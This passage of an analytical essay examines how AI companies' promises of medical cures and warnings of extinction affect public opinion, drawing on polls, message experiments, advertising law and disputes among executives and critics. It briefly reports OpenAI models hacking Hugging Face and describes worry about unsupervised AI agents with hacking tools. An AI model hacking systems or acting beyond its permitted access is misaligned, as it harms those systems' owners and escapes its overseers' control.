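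Later promises are closer to what each company sells. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In April 2025 he told the television program *60 Minutes* that the end of disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". That September, Altman explained why OpenAI needed to build so many data centers, writing that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to find a cure for cancer or to tutor every student on earth.

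By 2026 some of the promises were about what AI could already do. In January Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors that one very talented person could now do projects that used to require big teams. The same month OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records to its chatbot, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI was much more modest about a medical product it was selling than Altman had been about future cancer research.

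### What a promise can earn

A promise to end disease advertises AI's power without frightening anyone. It also gives investors a market they can estimate, since health insurers already spend heavily on cancer drugs. And it gives legislators a reason to hold back on regulation, because a rule that slows AI might delay treatment for their sick constituents.

Drug companies are informed buyers, and they have paid for this kind of promise but offered far more for results. In January 2024 Isomorphic Labs announced partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis, which together paid $82.5 million upfront and agreed to pay up to about $2.9 billion more if the work reached certain milestones. Less than 3 percent of the possible total was guaranteed. Such terms are normal in the drug industry, where most candidates fail, so they do not reveal any special distrust of AI. Investors then put $600 million into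 Isomorphic in March 2025, before it had tested any of its own drugs in people.

A promise of longer life may help people accept the danger. Smith points out that, without radical progress in medicine, everybody alive today is almost certain to die within a century. A person who cared only about himself might therefore accept a 25 percent chance of dying within ten years in exchange for a 25 percent chance of living forever. An offer of faster office software could never justify such a risk. Smith thinks, however, that the laboratories press on mainly because they fear somebody worse will develop the technology first.

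### Cures threaten few people, and automation threatens many

A cure for Alzheimer's disease would hurt almost nobody. Some companies would lose sales of older drugs, and governments would have to pay pensions for longer, but no large group of voters would oppose it.

Economic promises are different, because the saving that attracts an employer often comes out of somebody's pay. Suppose a firm replaces an employee who earns $80,000 a year with software that costs $20,000 a year. The firm saves $60,000, the software company gets $20,000, and the employee loses the $80,000. National output may rise, and the employee may find a better job, but he has good reason to dislike the announcement. People who work in big teams have the same reason to dislike Zuckerberg's remark about such teams.

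Amodei says openly that he expects AI to make workers more valuable only for a while. If it does 90 percent of a job, people can concentrate on the other 10 percent and get much more done. In the long run, he thinks AI will become so capable and cheap that this will no longer work, and society will need a new way to support people. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might be part of it, but he admits that he has no clear answer.

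Smith ranks talk of this kind below even the extinction warning. He calls the claim that AI will make people economically obsolete "a huge own goal", but considers the warning "by far the less insane part" of the pitch because it comes with an offer. As he reads it, the company is saying that its own version of AI is less likely to kill you, and that regulation can reduce the danger further. Some of the scientists who developed nuclear technology and recombinant DNA also warned about their work and asked for rules.

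He compares AI to a cursed microwave that might end humanity but will certainly paralyze families, and the salesman suggests that those families go on welfare. Extinction would mean that the product had gone wrong, so a company can at least offer to prevent it, but AI that makes workers unnecessary has worked as advertised.

Surveys support the part of this argument about jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked American adults how they expected AI to affect thirteen areas of life over the next ten years. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a good effect than a bad one.

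| Area | Positive effect | Negative effect | Net | Asked in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 56.6% | 15.8% | +40.8 | February–March |
| Education and skills | 28.5% | 39.8% | −11.3 | June–July |
| The economy | 19.1% | 37.7% | −18.6 | February–March |
| Mental health and well-being | 16.8% | 47.6% | −30.8 | February–March |
| Employment and jobs | 11.6% | 58.0% | −46.5 | June–July |

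The center asked about some areas in the spring and others in the summer, so small differences between the rows mean little. The 87-point gap between medical research and jobs is far too large for the timing to explain. Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to expect a positive effect on medicine, at 57 percent each. On the economy, 25 percent of Republicans expected a positive effect, compared with 13 percent of Democrats.

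*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a poll of more than 7,300 adults which suggests that people dislike the economic promise for reasons other than disbelief in the growth. Positive answers exceeded negative ones by 10 points on whether AI would lead to faster economic growth, but negative answers were ahead by 30.4 points on whether it would create more jobs. This may also explain why the Annenberg figure for the economy is negative. Annenberg asked whether the effect would be good or bad, and people can expect an economy to grow without expecting to share in the gains. Persuading such people that growth will be even faster doesn't give them a reason to want it.

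U.S. adults have also become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Pew Research Center (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 percent in 2024, while only 5 percent expected more jobs. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent.

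The surveys offer less support for Smith's doubt that ordinary people believe in killer machines. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by September, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But concern is weaker than belief, and much alarming news had appeared since Smith wrote in March. None of these polls compared how people react when a company talks about extinction and when it talks about jobs, so Smith's ranking of the two mistakes remains a plausible guess.

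### Limits of the medical promise

Medicine is the companies' best subject, but its advantage is smaller than the Annenberg figures suggest. Navigator Research (2026), in *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling*, asked people in October how appealing they found various uses of AI. Medical advances and detecting cyberattacks each appealed to 67 percent, and finding useful information more quickly appealed to 68 percent. A company can therefore appeal to about as many people with a good search tool, which it can deliver now, as with a cure it may never find.

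People also seem to want AI in the laboratory more than in the doctor's office. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found that Americans were comfortable letting AI proofread or search online, but less comfortable letting it make medical diagnoses. Amodei's predictions for medicine include cures for depression, addiction and schizophrenia, yet nearly three times as many people in the Annenberg survey expected AI to harm mental health as expected it to help. They may have been thinking of the chatbots and social media they already know, while he was thinking of new drugs and tools for studying the brain.

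In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71 percent of respondents said AI companies were trying to encourage people to use AI for scientific and medical advances. But 78 percent said the companies wanted to replace human workers, and 78 percent said they wanted more power for themselves. Many respondents must have given all three answers, so people can believe that a company hopes to cure cancer and still expect it to take their jobs.

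### How a promise goes stale

A promise with a date is especially easy to check, and repeating it after the date has passed reminds everybody that it failed.

After its question-answering computer Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM promoted it as an aid to cancer doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a project to use Watson, then shelved the system without using it to treat patients. In 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business. Watson was a different technology from today's AI, so its failure is a poor guide to what current systems can do, but a hospital manager who remembers it has a reason to ask for evidence this time.

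Isomorphic Labs has already missed a target date. In January 2025 Hassabis said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year. A year later he put the first trials at the end of 2026. A one-year delay is ordinary in drug development and is little evidence of whether the drugs will work. It is still awkward for Hassabis, who has spoken of ending disease in about a decade, because the delay takes up about a tenth of that time.

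The longest promises are much safer for the people who make them. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024) quotes the closest thing to a date in Altman's essay. If "a few thousand" means two to five thousand, superintelligence would arrive between early 2030 and mid-2038, and Altman added that it might take longer. Amodei's five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists, and people can argue about whether it does. A doubled lifespan would be especially hard to check. Amodei notes that nobody could be sure of having achieved it within that period, because people would still have to live to 150.

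Even an undated promise loses credibility if a company repeats it for years and patients notice no difference. Amodei has admitted that the industry has not yet delivered the benefits it talks about. In medicine, AI has so far produced remarkable science and early trials.

The greatest success is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists all over the world use it, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Knowing a protein's shape can help chemists design a drug that acts on it, but they still have to find out whether the drug is safe and helps patients.

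One drug, rentosertib, has come further. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule to act on it. In 2025, Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported a trial in *Nature Medicine* in which 71 patients received one of three doses or a placebo for twelve weeks. The amount of air that patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98 milliliters in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 milliliters in the placebo group. This is evidence that AI can help find a useful medicine. But each group had fewer than twenty patients, the trial was designed mainly to test safety, and twelve weeks is too short to show whether the drug extends patients' lives.

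Other candidates have done worse. In 2025 Recursion, an American company that uses AI to look for new uses for compounds, dropped a treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

In a 2024 article in *Drug Discovery Today*, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues examined how drugs discovered with AI had done in human trials. In the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In the second phase, which begins to test whether a drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about normal. Ten trials are too few to settle much. If the pattern holds, though, AI has become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates but has not yet improved the odds of choosing the right way to treat a disease, the ability on which the promised cures mostly depend.

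Shimabukuro (2026), in an assessment written with help from ChatGPT, reached a similar conclusion in June. The evidence that AI is accelerating biology was too strong to dismiss as hype, but clinical evidence did not yet support the elimination of most cancer or a doubled lifespan by about 2028 to 2033. That window is stricter than Amodei's own, which would run from 2031 to 2036 if powerful AI arrived in 2026. It is too early to say that Amodei was wrong, but the companies want credit now from patients who will have to wait for the trials.

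Economic promises are harder to check than medical ones. A drug either passes its trials or fails them, but growth has many causes, so a company can credit AI for a good year or claim that a bad one would have been worse without it. Workers who have seen colleagues lose their jobs are unlikely to wait for economists to agree before judging these promises.

### What the law does about exaggerated promises

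American regulators call it *AI washing* when a company exaggerates what its AI does or claims to use AI when it doesn't. They have punished it several times, mostly over products already on sale.

In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against Delphia, an investment adviser. Delphia had said it used machine learning on its clients' data, such as their spending and social media activity, to help choose investments. The SEC said Delphia had never built the ability to do this. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

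That September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive advertising, announced a case against DoNotPay, a company that sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC said DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had employed no lawyers to check the quality of its legal work. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to tell past subscribers about the limits of the service.

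Investigators could examine what Delphia's software did and ask DoNotPay for its test results, but no similar investigation could show that AI will not cure most cancers by 2036. The FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, and it usually wants scientific evidence for health claims. A company that sold a chatbot today as a cure for cancer would be in serious legal trouble, but an essay about what future systems might discover does not advertise a particular treatment. Praise too vague to test, such as calling the future too bright to describe, usually counts as *puffery*, which the law assumes reasonable buyers do not rely on.

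The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 also makes it harder for investors to sue, because it protects many forecasts by publicly traded companies from private lawsuits. A forecast is protected if the company identifies it as one and states the important reasons it might fail, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Amodei calls his predictions guesses and says they could very easily be wrong, which is an honest description and also roughly what a careful lawyer would advise him to say.

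The 1995 law's protection for forecasts does not cover statements made in connection with a company's first sale of shares to the public, which matters to OpenAI and Anthropic as they prepare to list their shares. A company that forecasts a cure for cancer in its prospectus will have to defend the claim without that protection, though courts may still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings. The law also never prevents the SEC from bringing its own case.

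## How the public responds to each message

Americans have high hopes for AI in medical research, but more of them are negative than positive about AI in general. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five national surveys from 2026 that asked about AI in different ways. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five.

Pew asked 3,488 adults in June how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent were equally concerned and excited. In March, Quinnipiac had asked 1,397 adults by telephone whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. With no middle answer offered, 34 percent said more good and 55 percent said more harm. AI's supporters therefore appear almost four times as numerous in the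 Quinnipiac survey, but they are a minority in both. Strong opinions were mostly negative in an October Ipsos survey, in which 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent called it "extremely good".

Most Americans also have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 45 percent did not trust them at all, another 29 percent did not trust them much, and 3 percent trusted them a lot.

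People keep using AI anyway. Navigator Research found in October that 56 percent of Americans used it every week, up seven points since December, and that about a third of those who viewed it unfavorably used it too. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in August, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). A bad public reputation evidently doesn't stop an AI company from growing very fast. It is more likely to hurt the company through voters, who can use chatbots and still oppose the data centers that run them.

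### Baker's charge and Amodei's reply

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that Dario Amodei's warnings had helped fuel the public's dislike of AI and its opposition to data centers. He worried that this hostility was making business difficult for AI companies and might make the United States lose its lead in the technology. Baker wrote on X that Amodei was about to run one of the most important companies in the world and should try to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry", as PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* (2026) reported.

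Baker also repeated a rumor that Amodei expected Anthropic might eventually be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker thanked another user for the correction, but went on to write, in a post that Amodei quoted in his reply, that serious people in Silicon Valley believed the rumor because it was "consistent with Dario's public messaging". If Baker is right, a chief executive who often describes AI as overwhelmingly powerful makes it easier for people to believe that he wants that power for himself.

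Amodei, who rarely uses social media, answered at length on August 15. He denied being too negative and said he had discussed risks and benefits about equally. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports his complaint that people who post short clips of him choose the gloomy parts to get clicks. That may well be true, but his claim of balance is a little hard to reconcile with his 2024 essay on the benefits, in which he said he expected Anthropic to keep talking mostly about the risks.

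He agreed that the public's view of AI was a big problem. He blamed it on a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry, and said people always suspect such institutions of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought an advertising campaign would not fix this. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote in the passage that Willison quotes. Until then, Anthropic would be honest about the risks. He thought this would lose it no more trust than keeping quiet, and might even gain it some.

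*Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee doubted that cures would be enough. She replied that the pharmaceutical industry constantly produces new treatments and is still among the least trusted industries. People would also judge AI companies on their prices, their lobbying and how they shared the gains. Her comparison is good because drug companies have already done what Amodei proposes.

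Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) describes the messages Baker and Amodei argued over as warnings that AI could centralize power and destroy jobs on a large scale. Extinction was not their main subject, so Baker could be right that these warnings hurt the industry even if warnings of extinction do not.

### What the timing of the backlash suggests

Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement since 2021, when 37 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited. That share was 38 percent in December 2022 and 52 percent in August 2023, and it has stayed within about two points of 52 percent since.

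Almost the whole increase therefore came in eight months. They began just after the release of ChatGPT and included the extinction statement of May 2023, so Baker could attribute the increase to the warnings. But in the same months, millions of people first used a capable chatbot or read about what it might do to their jobs. The three years since then fit Baker's explanation less well, because executives and researchers warned more often and more starkly while the share of worried Americans hardly changed. Perhaps the first warnings had already frightened everyone susceptible to them.

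The decades-old distrust that Amodei cites already existed in 2021, so it cannot by itself explain why concern jumped in 2023. It could explain, though, why so many people reacted with suspicion to a new technology once they noticed it.

Amodei can also point out that few people know who he is. In Navigator's October survey, 83 percent of Americans were unfamiliar with him and only 12 percent viewed him unfavorably, so probably few people dislike AI because they dislike him. His warnings could still have an effect, since someone can read that half of entry-level office jobs may disappear and forget who said so.

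A June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland offers some support for Amodei. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that women and people with lower incomes worried more about AI than respondents in general. Richer people also tend to trust institutions more. The researchers suggest that many people see AI as part of a system that already works against them. This fits a crisis of trust, though poorer workers may simply have more reason to fear for their jobs.

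Opposition to data centers, which Baker particularly minded, also comes from concern about electricity bills, which people can have without having heard of superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites three separate trackers that found majority opposition for the first time in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77 percent of respondents worried that electricity rates would rise.

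Pollsters could do more to separate the two explanations. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a November question about the heads of "major AI companies," is typical in measuring how much people trust them but not why. A better study would interview the same people repeatedly, first measuring their trust in business and government, then recording which warnings they heard and whose opinion of AI fell. If Baker is right, opinion should fall most among people who heard the warnings, whatever they thought of business beforehand. If Amodei is right, it should fall most among people who were distrustful at the start, including those who never heard a warning. Both would be partly right if opinion fell most among distrustful people who heard a warning.

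### September 2026 as a test

A rough test of Baker's theory came three weeks after the dispute, on September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to Axios.

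Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, far more than earlier warnings. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg thinks that anger over data centers had prepared the audience, and that the post may also have set off what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, and they keep hearing it because others find it plausible. Both true and false claims can spread this way, so the number of views is no evidence that Coxon was right.

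Researchers call an event like this a *natural experiment* because it exposes many people to something at a known moment, even though no one planned a study. If extinction warnings turn the public against AI, opinion should have worsened after September 8.

| Poll | Answers compared | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more good – more harm in daily life | 34–55 (March) | 34–53 (September) |
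| Navigator | Favorable – unfavorable view of AI | 42–51 (September) | 46–45 (October 1–5) |

Quinnipiac published its later poll on September 30 and described the result as little changed. If each poll had about 1,400 respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of almost four points between them, so a two-point drop does not show that opinion changed. A small harmful effect could also go undetected in polls of that size.

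In Navigator's polls, AI's net favorability (the favorable share minus the unfavorable share) rose from −9 to +1. With 1,000 respondents in each poll, the margin of error for a change in net favorability is about eight points, and somewhat more once pollsters weight the answers to match the population. Opinion therefore probably did improve, but the true change may well be smaller than ten points.

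The two Navigator polls do not show that Coxon's warning made people like AI. Between the polls, President Trump met with the heads of technology companies and argued that AI companies should regulate themselves. Republicans' net favorability then rose 16 points to +15, almost exactly where it had been the previous December. They may have been following Trump's lead. The comparison also depends on whether Navigator conducted its September interviews before or after Coxon's post. If it conducted them afterward, the warning could have lowered favorability in September, and the October increase could have been a recovery.

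Quinnipiac's comparison has a different weakness. Its two polls were six months apart, and in that time OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the fight over data centers spread, and Altman and other OpenAI leaders gave their own warnings only days before Coxon's. Harmful and helpful effects could have cancelled each other out. And because the news reached the whole country at once, there was no unexposed group of Americans to compare against.

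Other polls show what people thought after the warning but not whether it changed their minds. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published ten days after Coxon resigned, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many of them probably felt that way before the warning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement. Quinnipiac's 2026 figure of 73 percent concerned about human survival came from a different question, so the two figures don't show a trend. Still, an extinction warning was unlikely to shock a public that mostly agreed with one three years earlier.

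A pollster who was interviewing people that week could measure the warning's effect better by comparing those who answered on September 7 with those who answered on September 9 or 10, since little else would have changed in between. For now, the polls suggest that even a very prominent extinction warning doesn't cause a sudden collapse in opinion of AI, but they can't rule out slow damage over several years.

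### Experiments that assign messages at random

Experiments avoid most of these problems. If researchers randomly choose who reads which message, the groups should differ only by chance beforehand, so a large difference afterwards must come from the message.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how people respond to different messages about AI in three experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines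 in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in the writing would not affect responses.

The extinction headlines slightly strengthened people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe. After only a minute or two of reading, people who had seen them gave answers on a five-point scale that were 0.28 points higher in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction makes people worry less about AI's present harms, as many critics of the AI companies believe. They found no consistent decrease. In the first experiment, readers of the extinction headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for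 testing many hypotheses. In the third and largest, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This is fairly good evidence against one version of the marketing hypothesis, in which companies warn of extinction so that the public will forget about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Such warnings don't seem to have that effect on people who read headlines. They might still distract legislators or newspaper editors, who have limited time and may spend it on extinction instead of other issues.

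In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans messages warning about AI. The group wants stricter regulation, and several of its members work for the Seismic Foundation. The eighteen messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The researchers asked which messages would make people most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

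They used a method called *maximum difference scaling*. Each participant saw four messages at a time, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling, and did this fifteen times. The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

If a message appeared 1,000 times, and people chose it as the most compelling 300 times and the least compelling 200 times, it would score 0.1. This method prevents people from calling every message important, which they can do when they rate each one separately.

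Of the six themes, jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, though adults aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Messages about children were the most reliable, since all three did about equally well.

The experiment gives some support to Smith's opinion that talk of lost jobs hurts AI companies more than talk of extinction. If campaigners gain most by talking about jobs, an executive who talks about jobs probably helps them. But the scores only rank the messages against one another, so an extinction message could come last and still persuade people. Nobody in the experiment read a warning that came from an AI company. The experiment also took place eleven months before Coxon's post, and a theme that seemed remote in 2025 may seem less remote now.

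Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposes much AI regulation, describes a very similar result in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He writes that a large study by a British group found that the extinction argument had "largely failed", while warfare and the environment resonated better, and that jobs and children motivated people to act. He does not name the study. The Seismic experiment is the closest published match, but it included no message about the environment and asked about weapons of mass destruction instead of warfare in general, so he may have meant another one. Ng suspects the people who test such messages of looking for whatever will frighten the public. That motive wouldn't make their measurements wrong, because they would still have every reason to find out which message works.

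Promises can also change opinions about policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, presented AI's effect on the environment either favorably or unfavorably to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The favorable version made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of government subsidies for adopting AI, all changes an AI company would want. If promises of cures have a similar effect, they would be valuable to a company that fears regulation.

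No published experiment appears to compare a benefit promise with an extinction warning from the same AI company and measure whether people then trust the company or want its product. Hoes and Gilardi came closest, since one of their groups read about benefits. But their messages were news stories, not company statements, and their article focuses on what people thought AI might do. In their second experiment, they also asked how powerful AI seemed and how people felt about it, which is close to the marketing hypothesis. The data are public, so other researchers could analyze those answers.

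The missing experiment would be cheap. Four groups would each read a different text, either a company's promise of cures, its warning of extinction, both, or a neutral statement of the same length. Comparing the group that read both with the group that read only the promise would show whether a warning makes the promise more believable, as the theory of two-sided messages predicts. Researchers would need about 400 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small difference between two groups, a fifth of a standard deviation. The total of 1,600 is about a third of the number in Hoes and Gilardi's last experiment. An AI company could run the experiment in a week, and at least one probably has.

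### How extinction can worry people and still rank below jobs

Although 73 percent of Americans are concerned about human survival, extinction does badly as a campaign message. The results differ partly because they come from different kinds of question. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned, and people can be concerned about several things at once, whereas Seismic made them choose between messages. Someone who worries a great deal about their job and somewhat about extinction would count as concerned in the poll but choose the message about jobs in the experiment.

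People also seem to think extinction less likely than other harms. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, participants thought that extinction would have about as large an impact as present harms, but rated it clearly lower for likelihood. Suppose a woman sees a 30 percent chance that AI will cost her her job within ten years, and a 2 percent chance that it will kill everyone. She can reasonably call a 2 percent chance of death alarming and still spend more of her time thinking about the job. (It is strange that participants did not expect extinction to have a much larger impact than bias or misinformation. Perhaps many of them used the top of the scale for anything serious.)

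Many people also fear humans misusing AI more than they fear AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent of Americans chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. The top concern in Navigator's survey, shared by 75 percent, was that bad actors would use AI for things like cyberattacks.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. The first is that people avoid thinking about death and become defensive when reminded of it. This idea, known as *terror management theory*, has weaker support than the paper implies. In 2022, Richard Klein and colleagues published a large multi-laboratory project that failed to reproduce one of the theory's standard results. The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth, so they find it hard to believe that today's chatbots could lead to something uncontrollable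 within a few years. The third is that people remember and care more about things they can connect with their own lives.

The last of these is the most convincing, because almost every adult has had a job or known somebody who lost one, while nobody has experienced extinction. Some people have seen software cause a job loss, or think they have. In King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, 32 percent of the public thought AI was mainly replacing workers and 24 percent thought it was mainly assisting them. Among employers, the figures were 12 and 56 percent.

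Nuclear war is a counterexample, since millions of people campaigned against it without having lived through one. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the public had seen Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that in the 1980s many people still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, extinction warnings should become more effective once people have seen AI systems do real damage, so a company takes a risk if it relies on such warnings seeming remote to the public.

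The preference for jobs has a limit too. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work but rarely saw it as a political matter. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

### "Then stop building it"

A warning can also damage a company's reputation by making it look hypocritical. Newport, a computer scientist, asks readers to imagine Ford announcing in a report that its F-150 trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this as long as "less cautious" car companies exist. He thinks AI companies talk exactly this way. In his view, companies that believe their products may cause the harm they warn of should stop building them and do all they can to stop everyone else, while companies that don't believe it are frightening millions of people for money. He considers both positions indefensible and wants the companies to explain what their products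 do and what they cost, as other companies do.

The economist Dean Baker (not the investor in the August dispute) makes the same objection with a different product. *The Big Whine* (Baker, 2026) describes a fertilizer company that announces its product is a terrible carcinogen and then keeps shipping it by the truckload.

The usual reply is that these comparisons leave out the rivals who would build AI anyway. If Ford stops making a truck that catches fire, the danger from that truck ends, but closing Anthropic would not stop OpenAI or Google from building AI. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals could therefore fully believe its own warning and still decide to continue.

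That reply is consistent, but it holds only if the company's presence makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the risk would be 20 percent without the company. If its safety research lowers the risk by two percentage points, but its competition makes rivals hurry and raises the risk by three, the company has raised the total to 21 percent and ought to stop. Nobody outside can measure these numbers, and every company in the race has a reason to judge its own effect too favorably. The reply also doesn't address Newport's demand that a company that believes in the danger work to stop its rivals.

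After Coxon's resignation, Newport sharpened his objection in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, AI agents with hacking tools and few restrictions that work for days without supervision. He writes that the companies could stop developing these agents with almost no effect on their expected revenue. This is a better proposal than closing down, because the companies would give up much less. But he probably underestimates the effect on revenue. Customers may not need an unrestricted hacking agent, but they pay a great deal for agents that can work alone for a long time, and that ability is a large part of what worries the researchers.

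He has also moved away from the marketing hypothesis. In the later article he guesses that the companies pursue such systems because their leaders believe in a kind of technological salvation, and says they are acting "outside market interest". He is still just as angry at them, and he welcomes Gary Marcus's call for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. A critic who becomes convinced that a company is sincere can therefore still support a boycott of its products.

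### Why airlines do not advertise safety

Amodei's approach could be bad marketing even if his reasons for it are good. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that a company that keeps talking about safety reminds people of danger. According to the historian Richard Popp, airlines had unwritten rules by the 1930s against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements, because these might make readers think of a crash. Airlines still have to give safety briefings on board, and many have turned them into short films and songs.

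Gioino cites Pan Am as a cautionary example. During a wave of hijackings and bomb threats in the 1980s, the airline ran a campaign to reassure passengers about its security. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people.

Pan Am's mistake, however, was different from the one Gioino attributes to Amodei. Pan Am told passengers they were safe when they were not, whereas Amodei says that AI is dangerous and that nobody has yet solved the problem. If a disaster happened, people could not accuse him of having promised that it wouldn't. The example is a better argument against a company that tells the public its AI is under control.

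Airlines can also keep quiet about risk because others vouch for their safety. Governments certify aircraft and investigate crashes, and passengers know that almost every flight lands safely. AI companies have no comparable record for systems that do not exist yet. Their silence would not reassure the many Americans who already worry about human survival, and some of them would think the companies were hiding something. Amodei makes roughly this defense himself when he argues that people instinctively understand that the risks are real.

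Some companies have done well by talking about danger. Volvo has advertised the safety of its cars for decades, and Amodei has told *Fortune* that Anthropic's emphasis on safety reassures corporate customers. But a company that warns of extinction can't sell its customers protection from it, as Volvo sells drivers protection in a crash.

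## Whether warnings win companies favourable rules

A warning that puts off customers could still benefit a company if it led to friendlier laws. In the political version of the marketing hypothesis, a leading company warns lawmakers that AI is dangerous. The lawmakers, who know much less about AI than the company, write safety rules with its help. The rules burden small competitors far more heavily than the company, and some of those competitors give up.

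This would be a case of *regulatory capture*, in which regulation is bent to serve the firms it should restrain. Wei, Ezell and colleagues add in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that the resulting policy must go against the public interest and result from the industry's influence. A company that asks for a good rule and gets it is therefore not engaged in regulatory capture. To tell whether a case is capture, one has to look at which rules the companies asked for and whom those rules would have burdened.

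### How a rule can help a company that must obey it

The economic idea behind the theory is *raising rivals' costs*, which means supporting a rule that burdens competitors more than oneself. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells below cost until a smaller one goes bankrupt. The large firm loses money faster than its victim because it sells more, and it can only hope to earn the money back later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if no rival leaves the market. One way to raise them is through a mandatory product standard, which they thought "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

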